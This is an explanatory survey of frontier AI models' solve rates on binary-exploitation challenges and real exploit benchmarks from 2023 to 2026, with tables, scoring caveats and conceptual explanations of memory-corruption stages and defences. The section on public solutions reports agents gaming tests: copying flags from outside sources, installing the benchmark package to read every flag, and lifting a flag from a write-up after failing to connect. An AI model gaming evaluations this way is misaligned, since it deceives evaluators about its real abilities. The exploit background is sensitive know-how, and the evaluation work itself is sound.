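# How often frontier AI models solve binary-exploitation challenges, 2023 to 2026

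## What a binary-exploitation challenge asks and how success is counted

Binary exploitation means making a compiled program do something its designers did not mean to allow, usually by corrupting its memory. Competition players call it "pwn". In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, the organizers hide a secret string, called the flag, that the program should never reveal, and a player solves the challenge by retrieving it. Researchers now give the same challenges to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the output and try again.

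In the roughly three years since 2023, models' solve rates on established tests have risen from low to nearly perfect, and in 2026 the strongest models began to build complete exploits for real, well-defended software. This supports forecasts that AI agents will soon build exploits often, but not yet that they will do so reliably, since one model scored 100% on older bugs but only 39% on recent ones.

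The 39% comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its model of that name. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI worried that those bugs were in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 newer ones from June to August 2026, on which the model scored 39.0%. That figure probably understates the model's ability, because some of the 20 bugs may not allow a full exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and that building exploits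 would then require far less expertise.

### Memory corruption on the stack and the heap

C and C++ programs store data at numbered memory addresses, and neither language checks that a write stays inside the space reserved for that data. A memory-corruption bug lets input change memory that it should not be able to change. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that memory-safety flaws, which include memory corruption, make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

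One example is a small guest-book server that asks each visitor for a name, then lets the visitor write, read, change and delete notes. A file on the same machine holds the flag. The server has permission to open that file, but none of its commands do so.

The name is stored on the stack, the region of memory that holds temporary data for running functions. The programmer reserved room for 32 characters but forgot to check the name's length. The return address, where the processor continues when the function ends, is stored nearby, and a long enough name overwrites it. The compiler sets most of this layout in advance, so an attacker with a copy of the program can work out how far the return address is from the name.

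The notes go on the heap, the memory a program requests and releases while running. Suppose the delete command releases a note's memory but leaves its number valid. The visitor can still read and change note 3, although the server may since have reused that memory for something else. The memory's contents depend on every request and release so far, so the attacker has to steer that sequence. The records of which pieces of memory are free are often stored among the data, so a stray write can break the program several steps later. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, describes a failed run in which the agent triggered a heap bug correctly but damaged those records in doing so, then kept retrying an approach that could no longer work.

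### From a bug to control of the program

Fujiwara and colleagues divide an exploit into five stages. The first is discovery, which in the guest book means noticing, often from machine code alone, that nothing limits the name's length or that deleted notes stay usable. The attacker then triggers the bug, for instance with a name so long that the server crashes. The third stage is an address leak, in which the attacker gets the program to reveal where its code or data sits in memory during that run. A deleted note can leak an address if its memory now contains addresses that the server stores for its own use.

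After learning the addresses, the attacker builds primitives, which are controlled, reusable abilities gained from a bug, such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. Being able to read any address on demand counts as a primitive, but seeing a few stray bytes through a stale note does not. In the last stage, the attacker achieves the goal, usually through a control-flow hijack, which makes the processor execute instructions at an address the attacker chooses. In the guest book, those instructions would open the flag file. Other challenges require the attacker to gain administrator rights on the machine or escape from a virtual machine.

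The order matters because each stage depends on what the earlier ones produced. In one challenge described by Fujiwara and colleagues, an agent gained control over where the processor would go next without having leaked any addresses. It had no valid address to send the processor to, so the program crashed and the agent had to start its design again. Failures also compound across stages. An agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each of five stages would finish about one exploit in three. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the process more finely, into 16 separately checked capabilities.

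### What defences add to the work

A mitigation is a defence that makes bugs harder to exploit without removing them. One example is address space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads parts of the program at unpredictable addresses. Without ASLR, an attacker could read the needed addresses from a private copy of the guest book instead of first getting a leak from the running server, which is usually necessary with ASLR and is why the leak is a separate stage.

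A stack canary is a secret value placed between a function's data and its return address. The program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if the value has changed. A name long enough to reach the return address would also overwrite the canary, so the attacker must learn the secret value or corrupt something the canary does not protect. A canary does not prevent attacks that use the stale notes on the heap.

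When a program runs in a sandbox, the attacker must also escape it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the V8 heap sandbox replaces raw addresses in JavaScript objects with limited positions in a table. Corrupting an object then no longer gives direct access to the rest of memory. The attacker can still build read and write primitives inside the sandbox, but needs a way out to reach the whole process. Running code in the full V8 process still does not give control of the computer, and Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over a single browser tab.

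ExploitGym tested how much these defences hinder AI agents by taking the bugs each model had exploited with defences off and having it try them again with defences on. Claude Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. Part of the fall may be chance, because a model that exploits a bug half the time will, on average, fail half of its retries even if nothing else changes. But drops of more than 70% are hard to explain by chance alone, and the remaining successes show that the strongest models of that spring could sometimes get past standard defences.

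### Three kinds of test

Evaluators have made their tests harder as models improved. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has moved since 2023 from chat-window questions to CTF challenges and then to simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reprinted by OODA Loop). The published numbers for binary exploitation come mainly from CTF challenges, crash reproduction, and complete exploits for real bugs.

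CTF challenges are the oldest of these and have the clearest scoring rule, since the agent either returns the flag or does not. Fujiwara and colleagues, for example, ran each vulnerable program in one container and the agent in another, generated a random flag, and allowed three 60-minute attempts. The programs are small, though, and their authors planted the flaw, so a solution nearly always exists. Players also publish their solutions afterwards, and a model trained on them may remember an answer. Fujiwara and colleagues therefore used only contests held after the models' training cutoff, the date their training data ends.

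CyberGym tests crash reproduction on real software, using 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the source code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues compile the programs with sanitizers, which are built-in checks that halt a program at the first illegal memory access. An input succeeds if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The top scores in the original paper were around 20%. In November 2026, Ding and Wu's *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* examined a run in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reached 85.3%.

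The rule detects a difference between the two versions, but not which bug caused it. One GLM-5.3 input passed by triggering an unrelated flaw in a font library, which the repaired version also fixed. Ding and Wu traced all 1,286 passes in the run and judged that 89 had hit a different bug, while another 10 had too little evidence to decide. Counting only passes judged to hit the intended bug lowers the score to 78.8%. This figure is an estimate because a language model did much of the tracing. The rule can also miss successes. In 205 tasks, the "repaired" version still contains a flaw that fits the description, so a model that finds it may crash both versions and get no credit.

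Crashing a program does not by itself give an attacker control of it. In the guest book example, an overlong name that crashes the server completes two of the five stages, but the attacker still cannot read the flag file. Many crashes cannot be developed into a working exploit. CyberGym could not measure the remaining stages because a sanitizer stops the program at the point where an exploit would begin to take effect.

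ExploitGym therefore uses ordinary application programs rebuilt without sanitizers. It has 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in applications and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent starts from an input that already triggers the bug and has to turn it into unauthorized code execution. As in a CTF, it proves success by capturing a protected flag. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and rejects exploits that relied on some other bug. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 157 and 120 of them counted after this check. For a forecast about attackers, the total flag counts arguably matter more, since an attacker can use any bug that works.

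ExploitBench, the other main test of complete exploits, uses 41 bugs in the V8 browser engine, with the engine's normal defences switched on. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested reached the vulnerable code on nearly every bug and often crashed the engine. Under the standard setup, none of them ran code of its own choosing, while Mythos Preview, then closed to the public, did so on 18 of the 41 bugs. The gap between Mythos Preview and the other models would have looked much smaller if the test had counted only crashes.

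### Solve rates and repeated attempts

A solve rate is the share of challenges a model solves under stated rules on attempts, time and tools. The rate can rise with a longer time limit or a better harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, passes messages and sets limits. The number of attempts needs particular care because it changes what the rate means.

Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a challenge succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

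pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the chance of success on each attempt is p = 5% and the model makes k = 30 independent attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Pass@30 is therefore about 79%, which readers may mistake for the success rate on a single attempt.

Cybench is a set of 40 CTF challenges. AI World, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on it at pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, and that Mythos Preview scored 100% on the first attempt. These scores look the same, but a model with a 14% chance per attempt on every challenge would reach 99% at pass@30. Opus 4.6 may have been far better than that, but its success rate per attempt can't be determined from its pass@30 score alone. Scores near the maximum also hide differences between models that are given the same number of attempts.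 Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces some of the early confusion about Mythos Preview to tests on which it and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum.

The formula works for a single challenge but not for an average over many. On SRE-Bench, which tests the ability to work out what a compiled program does, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI. If the model had a 55.9% chance of solving each task, four independent attempts would have solved 96% of them. The real gain was much smaller, presumably because the model could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Extra attempts help most with the tasks in between.

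Whether pass@1 or pass@30 is the better guide depends on the attacker. Someone who can test exploits in private on a copy of the target needs only one success, can see at once whether an attempt worked, and loses only time and computing on the other 29. A forecast that agents will build exploits *reliably* is a claim about p. The reliability of the finished exploit is a separate matter, since it may work only some of the times it is run. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers may get a single try at a live target, so an unstable exploit can be worth little even if the model produced it on the first attempt.

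### The models compared

A reasoning-trained model is one trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding successful results, to work through a problem at length before it answers. The main generations since 2023 are these:

- March 2023: GPT-4, from OpenAI. Not reasoning-trained.
- May and June 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Not reasoning-trained.
- September 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, the company's first reasoning-trained model.
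- February to August 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. All reasoning-trained, though users can run some of them with the long reasoning switched off or reduced, as the CyberGym researchers did with GPT-5.
- Early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Reasoning-trained, as are all the later models below.
- April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) Anthropic (2026) dated 7 April, along with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.
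- June and July 2026: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, then GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Fable is the version for general use, with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026); Mythos is the same model with fewer of them.
- By autumn 2026: Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra.
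- November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, then GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, covered by OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

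## Solve rates on established competition challenges, 2023 to 2026

Models' scores on binary exploitation alone rose from 0 of 4 challenges in 2023 and 3 of 39 in 2024 to 5 of 9 in May 2025. These figures come from different tests with different numbers of attempts, so they show that models improved but not by how much. From autumn 2025, the scores in Anthropic's reports mostly combine binary exploitation with web, cryptography and other challenges, so separate binary-exploitation results are scarcest for the months when models improved fastest. The combined scores kept rising, and by April 2026 Anthropic's strongest models solved every Cybench challenge the company ran.

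Three public tests and one private suite include binary-exploitation (pwn) challenges. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists results by category for InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) uses challenges from a university contest, and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses professional-level ones. Anthropic reports results from its private suite in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

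The table gives pwn results only. Dates are those of publication, and a challenge counts as solved if any of the listed attempts succeeded.

| Date | Model | Test | Pwn solved | Attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | InterCode-CTF | 0 of 4 | 1 | Turtayev and colleagues |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | NYU CTF Bench | 3 of 39 | 5 | Shao and colleagues |
| June 2024 | GPT-3.5 | NYU CTF Bench | 1 of 39 | 5 | Shao and colleagues |
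| June 2024 | Claude 3 | NYU CTF Bench | 1 of 39 | 5 | Shao and colleagues |
| June 2024 | Mixtral, LLaMA | NYU CTF Bench | 0 of 39 each | 5 | Shao and colleagues |
| 2024 | Eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview | Cybench | 2 challenges, pooled with other puzzles | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | InterCode-CTF, reduced | 1 of 1 | 5 | Turtayev and colleagues |
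| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's suite | 3 of 9 | 30 | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's suite | 5 of 9 | 30 | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's suite, changed | a bar on a chart out of 7 | 30 | Anthropic |

None of these scores separates heap challenges from stack challenges, so they provide little direct support for a forecast about heap exploitation. Anthropic breaks its results down by difficulty, and the public tests break theirs down only by category.

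### The public tests of 2023 and 2024

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. According to Zhang and colleagues, InterCode-CTF's makers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each challenge. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 but none of the four in the binary-exploitation category. However, *InterCode* also shows an example run in which GPT-4 works on a "binary exploitation" task and submits a flag at the end. Either that flag was wrong or the results list the task under another category, in which case the set contains more than four challenges that resemble binary exploitation.

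In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues' agent solved 81 of 85 tasks from the same set. They described the binary-exploitation category as saturated, though it contained only one challenge, which the agent solved. They had dropped 15 of the original tasks, mostly because the tasks depended on internet resources that no longer existed, and those 15 included three of the four binary-exploitation challenges. The change from 0 of 4 to 1 of 1 in this category therefore reflects a single solved challenge.

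The total of 81 is more informative, mainly because it shows how much the early scores depended on the harness. With the original setup of ten commands and one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 remaining tasks, GPT-4o 26 and o1-preview 49. With ten attempts, GPT-4o solved 43. Turtayev and colleagues then gave GPT-4o more tools, let it see its full command history and had it write down a thought before each command, which raised its score to 83%. Some of the success may also have come from memory. An agent told to submit flags without solving anything got nine right, though seven of those were on tasks that were probably easy enough to solve in a step or two. The researchers concluded that part of the set was probably in the training data, but they believed most of the gain was real.

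They also cite a similar effect for memory corruption. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests whether models can exploit flaws in short pieces of code. In Project Naptime, Google's Project Zero security team redesigned the agent and raised scores from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption. These were not competition challenges, so they are not in the table, but the results suggest that low scores from 2023 and early 2024 understated what models could do at the time.

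NYU CTF Bench has by far the most pwn challenges in the table. Shao and colleagues took 200 challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual contest, and checked that each one still worked. Of the 39 pwn challenges, 29 came from qualifying rounds and 10 from the harder finals. Each model had five attempts per challenge and the same 48-hour limit as the original competitors. GPT-4 solved three of the 39 pwn challenges (7.69%).

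Some of the 39 challenges require much less than a full exploit. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes one called puffin, worth 75 points out of a possible 500. An overlong input changes a neighbouring variable, and the program then prints the flag. The solver needs no leaked address or reusable primitive, and so can skip two of the five stages. Shao and colleagues note that well-defended programs, by contrast, may require heap exploitation. GPT-4 solved 3 of the 39. The solve rate alone doesn't show which kind these were, but given the range of difficulty, a reasonable guess is that they were the easier kind.

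The zeros for Mixtral and LLaMA are hard to interpret. These open models had no built-in way to call tools, so the researchers translated every request into a format the models could follow. Both models failed every challenge in every category, and the paper classes all the failures as wrong answers. The models may have failed as much because they could not operate the tools as because they could not exploit the programs.

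GPT-4's solve rate on pwn challenges was slightly above its overall rate on NYU CTF Bench, which *CyberEvolver* (2026) calculates as 10 of 200, or 5.0%. It did better only in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), where it solved 9.8%. Later work on the benchmark tends not to show pwn results separately. *CTFusion* (2026) charts its rerun by competition year, and *CyberEvolver* plots the best overall score from each paper.

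Cybench is much harder than either of these sets but has only two pwn challenges among its 40. Zhang and colleagues drew the 40 challenges from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. They measured difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They consider one of the top-rated challenges in NYU CTF Bench about as hard as a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes.

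Without hints, none of the eight models solved any task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. This was still true when the researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts and a choice of harnesses. The main results are averages over all 40 tasks, so they do not show whether any model solved either of the two pwn tasks.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* breaks the 2024 runs down by task, but it gives partial credit for subtasks, which are intermediate questions such as which file contains the flaw. On that scale o1-preview averages 0.22, though it captured the flag on only 10% of tasks when working without hints. Developers can use partial credit to see where a model got stuck, but treating it as a solve rate would more than double the number of flags attributed to o1-preview.

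### Anthropic's nine pwn challenges

Anthropic built the challenges in its suite with outside experts and rated their difficulty with SOLVE, a scoring system that accounts for how hard the flaw is to find and how hard the exploit is to develop. Easy challenges should take a person less than an hour and a half, medium ones up to four hours, and hard ones much longer. Anthropic calls these estimates very rough.

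| Model, May 2025 | Easy | Medium | Hard | All pwn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 |

The models had 30 attempts at each challenge. By the pass@k formula, Opus 4's chance of success per attempt was probably below 10% on the four challenges it never solved, but it could have been anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100% on the five it solved. The 5 of 9 result is therefore closer to an upper limit on what Opus 4 could solve than to a measure of what it solved reliably. Nine challenges are also too few to rank the two models with confidence.

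Anthropic counted Cybench tasks in its category totals, so up to two of the nine challenges may be public. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of the 39 Cybench tasks, so that total does not show the gap between them in pwn.

Anthropic saw these challenges mainly as a way to rule out danger. It thought a model that could not solve them consistently was unlikely to conduct cyber operations by itself or help experts much. By that standard, the May 2025 results were reassuring about hard exploits but much less so about easy ones.

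The published results for Claude Opus 4.5 cannot be added to this series. The card again lists nine pwn challenges (five easy, two medium and two hard), but the chart beneath that list counts solves out of seven, with no explanation of which two are missing. Opus 4's earlier score of 5 of 9 would become 5 of 7 (71%) if Anthropic dropped two challenges the model had failed, or 3 of 7 (43%) if Anthropic dropped two it had solved.

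The description and chart in the Opus 4.5 card also give different challenge counts for other categories. The description lists 15 web challenges but the chart shows 13, and the counts differ similarly for cryptography (22 and 18), reverse engineering (8 and 6), and network (4 and 6). The card also repeats the May card's remark about the first unassisted network solve by a Claude model. Anthropic probably reused its old description after changing the tests.

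Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reported average success on a single attempt over 23 private challenges, which Anthropic developed with the security-testing company Irregular. It reported gains over earlier Claude models in almost every category, mostly on medium and hard challenges, and near-zero scores on those rated expert. It also shows pwn results as one bar in a chart. These single-attempt averages on a new set of challenges are not comparable with counts based on 30 attempts, so the only comparable results for this suite are the two from May 2025.

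### Totals that pool every kind of puzzle

The pooled totals have fewer gaps. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports top Cybench scores of 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025. Most models scored below 25% through late 2024, and scores rose fastest in the second half of 2025. For 2026, *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports perfect scores on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic could run.

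| Date | Model | Test | All puzzles solved | Attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | InterCode-CTF | 40 of 100 | 1 | Turtayev and colleagues |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | NYU CTF Bench | 10 of 200 | 5 | *CyberEvolver* |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cybench | 7 of 40 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | InterCode-CTF, reduced | 81 of 85 | 5 | Turtayev and colleagues |
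| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Cybench | 22 of 39 each | 30 | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cybench, subset | 60% | 1 | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Cybench, subset | 82% | 1 | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Cybench, subset | 35 of 35 each | 1 | *Section 3* |

The Cybench rows understate how quickly models improved during 2025. In May, Opus 4 solved 56% of the challenges with up to 30 attempts at each. Sonnet 4.5, released in September, solved an average of 60% with one attempt and passed 80% with 30. Opus 4.6's perfect score is also more impressive than its pass@30 result suggested, because it apparently needed only one attempt per challenge.

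Small differences in these percentages mean little. Opus 4.5 scores 82% on Cybench in its own card and 89% in *Section 3*. The later figure probably comes from the 35-challenge subset, and other settings may also have differed. Irregular says that its chart combines scores on different subsets and that some older results have been lowered because the models had seen the answers.

For someone interested in pwn, the mix of challenges is a bigger problem. Pwn makes up about 20% of NYU CTF Bench but only 5% of Cybench and 4% of InterCode-CTF. A model could solve 38 of Cybench's 40 challenges, or 95%, without solving either of the two in pwn, so Opus 4.5 may have reached its 82% without solving either. A perfect score means the model solved every pwn challenge in the set, but on Cybench that is at most two.

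Pwn solve rates seem to have roughly tracked overall rates where both are available. On NYU CTF Bench, GPT-4 solved 7.7% of pwn challenges and 5.0% of all challenges. In May 2025, Anthropic reported solve counts for 58 challenges across web, cryptography, pwn, reverse engineering and networks. Opus 4 solved 53% overall and 56% in pwn, while Sonnet 4 solved 43% overall and 33% in pwn. In these small samples, pwn was neither much easier nor much harder than the other categories, so pwn scores probably also rose steeply in late 2025.

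Irregular's private tests add some support because they include harder challenges and models are less likely to have memorized the solutions. Its fixed set of "Atomic Tasks" covers binary exploitation, cryptographic analysis, network protocols and other skills. Success rates on the easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months. On the hard tasks, they stayed near zero until mid-2025, then climbed to about 60% by late autumn. These tasks require models to find flaws and build exploits from start to finish, sometimes by combining several vulnerabilities.

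Irregular averaged the results of the most capable public models at each date, and the 60% is not a pwn score. The harnesses also changed over the period. Irregular attributes the rise to a mixture of better reasoning, training data and tooling, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from reasoning training.

Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* found that in September the model still could not solve most hard challenges, and concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In some runs the model listed several possible solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them, either because it had low confidence that they would work or because it lost track among too many options. A harness that made the model test its ideas could presumably have fixed some of those failures.

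### Claude in live competitions, 2025

Unlike the older tests, live contests use challenges that are new to every entrant and allow models to be compared with human teams. Anthropic entered Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions between February and June 2025. Two were about defending networks, and in the other five, teams solved challenges for points. Claude's results in those five varied greatly with the difficulty of the event.

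| Date, 2025 | Competition | Challenges Claude solved | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | PicoCTF, for high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 teams |
| March | HackTheBox AI vs Human | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 teams |
| April | PlaidCTF | 0 | |
| April | DEF CON qualifier | 0 | |
| June | Airbnb, for technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 teams |

Claude solved the easier challenges quickly, but more time did not help much after that. In the Airbnb contest, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and stood in fourth place, then solved only two more over the next two days. Tools helped a good deal at PicoCTF. Claude made its slowest progress there while a researcher pasted challenges into a chat window by hand, and far better progress once it could run commands in Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in security tools.

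These results pool all categories, so the high scores are weak evidence about binary exploitation (pwn). The zeros are more useful, because a model that solves nothing has solved no pwn. Claude made numerous attempts at PlaidCTF, which includes pwn, reverse engineering and web attacks, and solved nothing. About 70% of the human teams that entered also solved nothing, so the result places Claude below strong specialists but not below the typical entrant. A week later, Claude also solved nothing at the DEF CON qualifier, one of the hardest events of the year, as Anthropic had expected after PlaidCTF.

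The April zeros fit the other evidence from that spring. Opus 4 failed both of Anthropic's hard pwn challenges in May, with 30 attempts at each, and solve rates on Irregular's hard tier were still near zero. Models of that generation could solve easy pwn challenges and occasionally a medium one, but not hard ones.

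## Results on competition challenges newer than the models

Fujiwara and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 11 of 28 binary-exploitation (pwn) challenges from contests held after its training cutoff, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 solved 16. By comparison, Opus 4.6 solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic could run. Part of the gap comes from the mix of challenges, since Cybench has only two in pwn. But Cybench's challenges are also old enough for the models to have read the solutions during training, unlike the 28 newer ones.

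### What public solutions do to a score

A model can learn a challenge's flag or, more usefully, the method for solving it from write-ups, the solutions that players publish. Testing on contests held after the model's training cutoff prevents this, at least for those exact challenges.

*CTFusion* tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five live contests in July and August 2025 and on 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges from 2017 to 2023. The models had three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each. Across all categories, they solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Players' ratings suggest that the live contests were somewhat harder on average, which would explain part of the gap, but the researchers could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorization. The paper reports separate pwn results only for the old set, where the models solved between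 2 and 6 of 34 challenges.

The researchers also told two models not to use prior knowledge of the challenges. Their solve rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, or 14 fewer solves out of 360. This is weak evidence of memorization, because some of the drop may be chance and the instruction may not stop a model from using prior knowledge.

Looking up answers is easier to prove. Adding web search to one agent raised its score on the old set from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from an outside source. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the answer from it. Agents may also find answers to recent contests, since write-ups may be online by the time researchers run their tests. Fujiwara and colleagues therefore discarded any run in which an agent opened a published solution.

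Agents seem to recite flags from memory much less often. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the logs of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four public sets. The six models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two language models labelled the steps in each log. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels.

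The agents recovered 1,056 flags. They obtained 72.9% by carrying out an attack and another 10.9% by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The logs did not support the remaining 16.2%. In 151 of those cases, the flag was visible somewhere the agent could read it. The agent remembered the flag or looked it up in only 17 cases, or 1.6% of all recoveries.

That 1.6% is probably a lower limit on the effect of public write-ups. A model that remembers how to solve a challenge and then carries out the attack leaves the same log as one that worked out the method itself, so Milner and colleagues would count both as real solves.

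Unsupported flags were most common on Cybench, at 31%. In one Cybench run, Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target, so it found the organizers' public files and took the flag from their write-up. Cybench scores can therefore overstate how often a model carried out an attack. The share of unsupported flags may differ in other harnesses, and Milner and colleagues do not report it for binary-exploitation challenges.

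Evaluators can also avoid contamination by keeping their challenges private. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes 12 private pwn challenges, whose memory layouts the testers can vary. With ten attempts at each challenge, Llama 4 Maverick solved one, and Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b solved two each, all of them easy. These open-weight models were well behind the best closed models of early 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how often frontier models solve such challenges.

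### Twenty-eight challenges from eleven contests

Fujiwara and colleagues collected their 28 challenges from 11 public contests held between September 2025 and March 2026. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex CLI, each its developer's own coding agent. Both received the same instructions and up to three 60-minute attempts at each challenge. The flags were random, so an agent could not pass by repeating one from a write-up.

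Claude Code solved 39% of the 28 challenges and Codex CLI solved 57%. With so few challenges, Claude Code's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%, so the study does not establish that Codex CLI was better. The harnesses also differed, so any real difference might not come from the models.

Two evaluators, each with more than five years' experience in binary exploitation, read the logs of the failed runs and identified the last stage each run completed. The table shows the number of challenges on which at least one attempt reached each stage, with Claude Code first and Codex CLI second. "Ordinary programs" run outside the operating system's kernel, in what the researchers call userland.

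| Target | Challenges | Bug found | Bug triggered | Address leaked | Primitive built | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, except heap | 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Heap | 7 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| Kernel | 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| JavaScript engine | 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Virtual-machine escape | 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
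| All | 28 | 27 / 26 | 26 / 26 | 15 / 18 | 12 / 19 | 11 / 16 |

The heap and userland challenges must be separate categories, although a footnote on the researchers' poster describes heap as a subset of userland. Claude solved none of the seven heap challenges, so if they were among the ten userland ones, it could have solved at most three userland challenges, but it solved seven. The totals also add up to 28 only if the two rows are separate.

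Together the agents solved 16 of 20 challenges on ordinary non-heap programs but only 2 of 14 on the heap. These samples are small, but if Claude's 11 solves had fallen at random among the 28 challenges, the chance of none being a heap challenge would be under 2%. For Codex, the chance of two or fewer heap solves would be about 9%. The evidence of a heap weakness is therefore fairly strong for Claude and only suggestive for Codex.

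The two agents solved three and four of the six kernel challenges, more than the researchers expected. Neither solved any of the three JavaScript-engine challenges, which are too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Where the attempts stopped

Claude and Codex usually found the bug. Claude found it in 27 challenges and Codex in 26, and each triggered it in 26. The largest drop came at the next step, leaking an address, which Claude did in 15 challenges and Codex in 18. After that they usually solved the challenge, Claude in 11 of its 15 and Codex in 16 of its 18.

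Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that address randomization (ASLR) is still an effective barrier to AI agents, though it stopped them mainly where a leak depended on memory whose state was hard to predict. On ordinary non-heap programs, Claude leaked an address in all nine challenges where it had triggered the bug, and Codex did so in nine of ten. Claude triggered the bug but failed to leak an address in five heap challenges, three kernel challenges, two JavaScript-engine challenges and one virtual-machine escape.

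Similarly, the researchers suggest that because the agents exploited many types of bug, the main obstacle is hidden state, meaning conditions inside the running program that the agent does not observe. Better debugging tools that let the agent check the heap after each step might therefore help as much as a better model.

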